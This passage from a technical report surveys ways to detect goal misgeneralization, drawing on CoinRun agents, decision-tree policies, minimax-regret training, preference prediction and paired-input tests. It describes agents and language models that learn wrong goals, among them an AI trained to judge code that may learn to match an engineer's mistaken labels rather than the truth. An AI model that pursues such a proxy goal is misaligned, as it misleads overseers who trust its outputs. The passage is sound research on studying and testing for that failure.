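It is also impractical for large systems. A grid of 400 squares has at most 400 goals of this kind, but nobody has a comparable list for a game that the agent sees as pixels, let alone sensible probabilities for each entry. The likelihoods are also hard to compute. The researchers suggest training a new agent on each candidate reward and checking how probable the observed trajectory is for that agent, but they call this option intractable in practice. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so 400 candidates would take 12,000 hours. The framework also doesn't naturally fit a system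 made up of several agents.

### Whether the system could have done the intended task

Shah and colleagues would count the agent at the foot of the ledge as a case of goal misgeneralization only if someone could quickly tune it to reach the coin.

For CoinRun, a team could briefly train a copy of the agent on levels with moved coins. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps. If the copy reliably collected moved coins after two million more, the original probably already had most of the necessary ability. If it needed 150 million, the original had a capability problem. Shah and colleagues give no figure for "quickly", so intermediate results would be debatable. Even brief training might teach the agent a missing skill instead of revealing one it had.

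A tester can sometimes change a language model's prompt without changing its weights. In the experiment with the characters Alice and Bob, Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the opening words "I am Alice" or "I am Bob" themselves and let the model continue. Before reinforcement learning, this test confirmed that each character behaved as planned.

After reinforcement learning, the model scored 63% on the A questions, close to the 65.1% it scored before the researchers added either character, so it had kept most of its ability.

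### Looking at the policy itself

In CoinRun, the critic assigned the highest value to the wall, but the actor ran through it. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every state.

Comparing the actor with the critic could reveal such a problem. If the actor continues confidently while the critic's estimate falls, the team can tell that something is wrong without first defining the intended goal. In this case, though, the mismatch appeared only because the researchers had made the wall permeable. Both parts largely ignored the coin, so comparing them in ordinary levels would not have revealed this.

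Another option is to train a policy that people can read, such as a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions. In an example from Marton (2026), *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a bank decides whether to grant credit by checking whether the customer already has a loan, then whether the balance is at least 10,354.5, then whether the customer is older than 26.5.

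*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. Some other methods lose information when producing a tree, so the tree people inspect may differ from the policy that earned the good score.

The researchers used SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid game with a goal and lava. They identified a weakness by reading the policy's decision tree before running the policy in changed levels. When they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected. They call this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck looks more like a capability failure. The experiment is better evidence that reading a policy can reveal a failure in advance than that it can reveal a wrong goal.

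Reading the tree could plausibly reveal a wrong goal in CoinRun. A tree with no test for the coin would have to ignore it, and the reader would only need to compare the tree's tests with the task. Unfortunately, a tree that received the screen as pixels would test one pixel at a time. Marton acknowledges that tree-based models have serious limitations with images and text, which most current networks process.

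The SYMPOL researchers then retrained their policy with domain randomization, which varies the levels at random during training. This does not always work. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained this way in randomly generated grid worlds still misgeneralized their goals. Ordinary training maximises average reward, so if one level in 1,000 separates the two goals, an agent that earns nothing in that level loses only about 0.1% of its average.

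The paper favours minimising the largest expected regret instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent earned there. In theory, this objective rules out goal misgeneralization in the setting the paper studies, even when training meets it only approximately. Existing regret-based methods did better than domain randomization, though they did not always find the policy required by the theory. An assessor could use the same measure, because adding easy levels to a test set does not lower the largest regret. The test set would still have to include a level in which the goals differ.

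### Predicting failures from training

A team that could predict what its training will produce would know what to test. Barzdukas and colleagues extended their experiment to six labels, A to F, and twenty characters, each answering questions under three labels and refusing the rest. They then used reinforcement learning on A, D and F. The model came to behave almost entirely as the one character that answers all three. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E. A team testing only on A, D and F would have seen steady improvement on three apparently different kinds of task.

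In another version the labels were years. The first character answered questions labelled 2024 or earlier and refused later ones, the second answered up to 2025, and the third up to 2026. At first the model behaved as the first character 78% of the time. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the second character dominant (81%), and further training on questions labelled 2026 made the third dominant (96%). Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

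The December 2025 draft of Part 3 requires regular tests on data from use, and those tests would catch the failure each January. But the company could retrain the model on the new questions, pass the tests, and have the same problem a year later. These characters were as artificial as Alice and Bob, but the researchers found the basic effect in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions.

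Brown and Young made quantitative predictions of what maze agents would pursue, using only their training history. In their model, each feature, such as red or cross-shaped, has a value, and an object is worth the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes those values until the object reaches a fixed target $T$. In the simplest version, the values $w$ become

$$w + \frac{T - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

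where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for the others. Suppose $T = 4$ and the agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Then the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Red keeps its value although the second stage never rewarded it. The cross gains value because it appears twice, and black gains only half of what it would have without the first stage. The researchers observed all three patterns in real agents. Given a choice between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts that this agent would pick the red one about 73% of the times it reaches either, even though its latest training was on black.

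The full model also lets some features count for more than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 adjustable settings, shared by 298 agents. The researchers compared its predictions with each agent's choices between 276 pairs of objects. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter only a little.

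This could help a tester choose which pairs of objects to try. But every agent had the same type of network and learned a simple task whose objects divide neatly into colours and shapes. There is little reason to expect similar accuracy for a language model, because there is no agreed list of features.

### Why behaviour never settles the goal

Any finite set of observations is consistent with many goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want that particular piece or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or claim it for later. Watching it run to the cheese once does not show which of these goals it has.

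Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by ten changes the description of the goal but not the best behaviour. The ambiguity matters when two goals require the same behaviour in every situation tried so far but different behaviour elsewhere.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalises this as goal-environment ambiguity. Let $U$ be the objective used in training, $\tilde U$ another objective, and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between the two objectives if

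$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } \mathcal{S},$$

where $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ is the set of policies that do best at $U$ under the distribution $\sigma$. Suppose the best policies for $\tilde U$ do very badly at $U$ somewhere outside $\mathcal{S}$. Then a training method that might produce any agent that is optimal in training might produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ there.

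In the paper's example, an AI is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer. The goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" lead to the same answers as long as the engineer makes no mistakes. They lead to different answers when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

The condition applies to whole distributions, so another billion CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not remove the ambiguity. A real team has even less information, since it sees only a sample from each distribution. But the result shows only that a wrong goal is possible, while Brown and Young are trying to predict which goal an agent will learn.

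An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards distinguish that goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues note that training in the monster game contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agent earned reward for apples and never for shields. The agent still learned to collect too many shields.

### Which tests could use paired data

Several of these measurements could fit the December 2025 draft of Part 3, which allows paired inputs that differ only in the property under test. Nobody appears to have tried this, so the judgements in the table are inferences from the draft's requirements.

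| Measurement | Possible with paired data? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate counts of deaths and wrong destinations | Yes | Someone has to name the wrong destinations |
| The same question under two labels | Yes | Someone has to suspect that the label matters |
| The critic's estimate with and without the coin | Yes, as a sensitivity test | The actor may pursue something else |
| Choice between two objects | Yes, by swapping the objects' positions | Consistent choices may fit several goals |
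| Shah and colleagues' capability check | Partly | A new prompt gives a clean pair, but retraining produces a different system |
| Probability test | Not for large systems | The data do not supply the list of goals or their probabilities |
| Reading a decision tree | No | It depends on a person's judgement of the policy |
| Predicting preferences from training | No | It can suggest pairs to test but is not a test of the finished system |

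The team still has to choose which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues suggest studying what fraction of the features that stayed fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when they change. A team with 20 such features, each with one alternative setting, would need 20 sets of pairs to vary them one at a time and more than a million to test every combination.

In a short written assessment of the CoinRun agent, the team could include the coin's position in the domain, prepare the 200 pairs of levels, and set two thresholds beforehand. For example, deaths may rise by at most two percentage points when the coin moves, and the agent may reach the end without the coin in at most 5% of levels. With the counts given earlier, the agent would meet the first threshold, since its deaths do not rise, but fail the second, since it reaches the end without the coin in 36% of levels.
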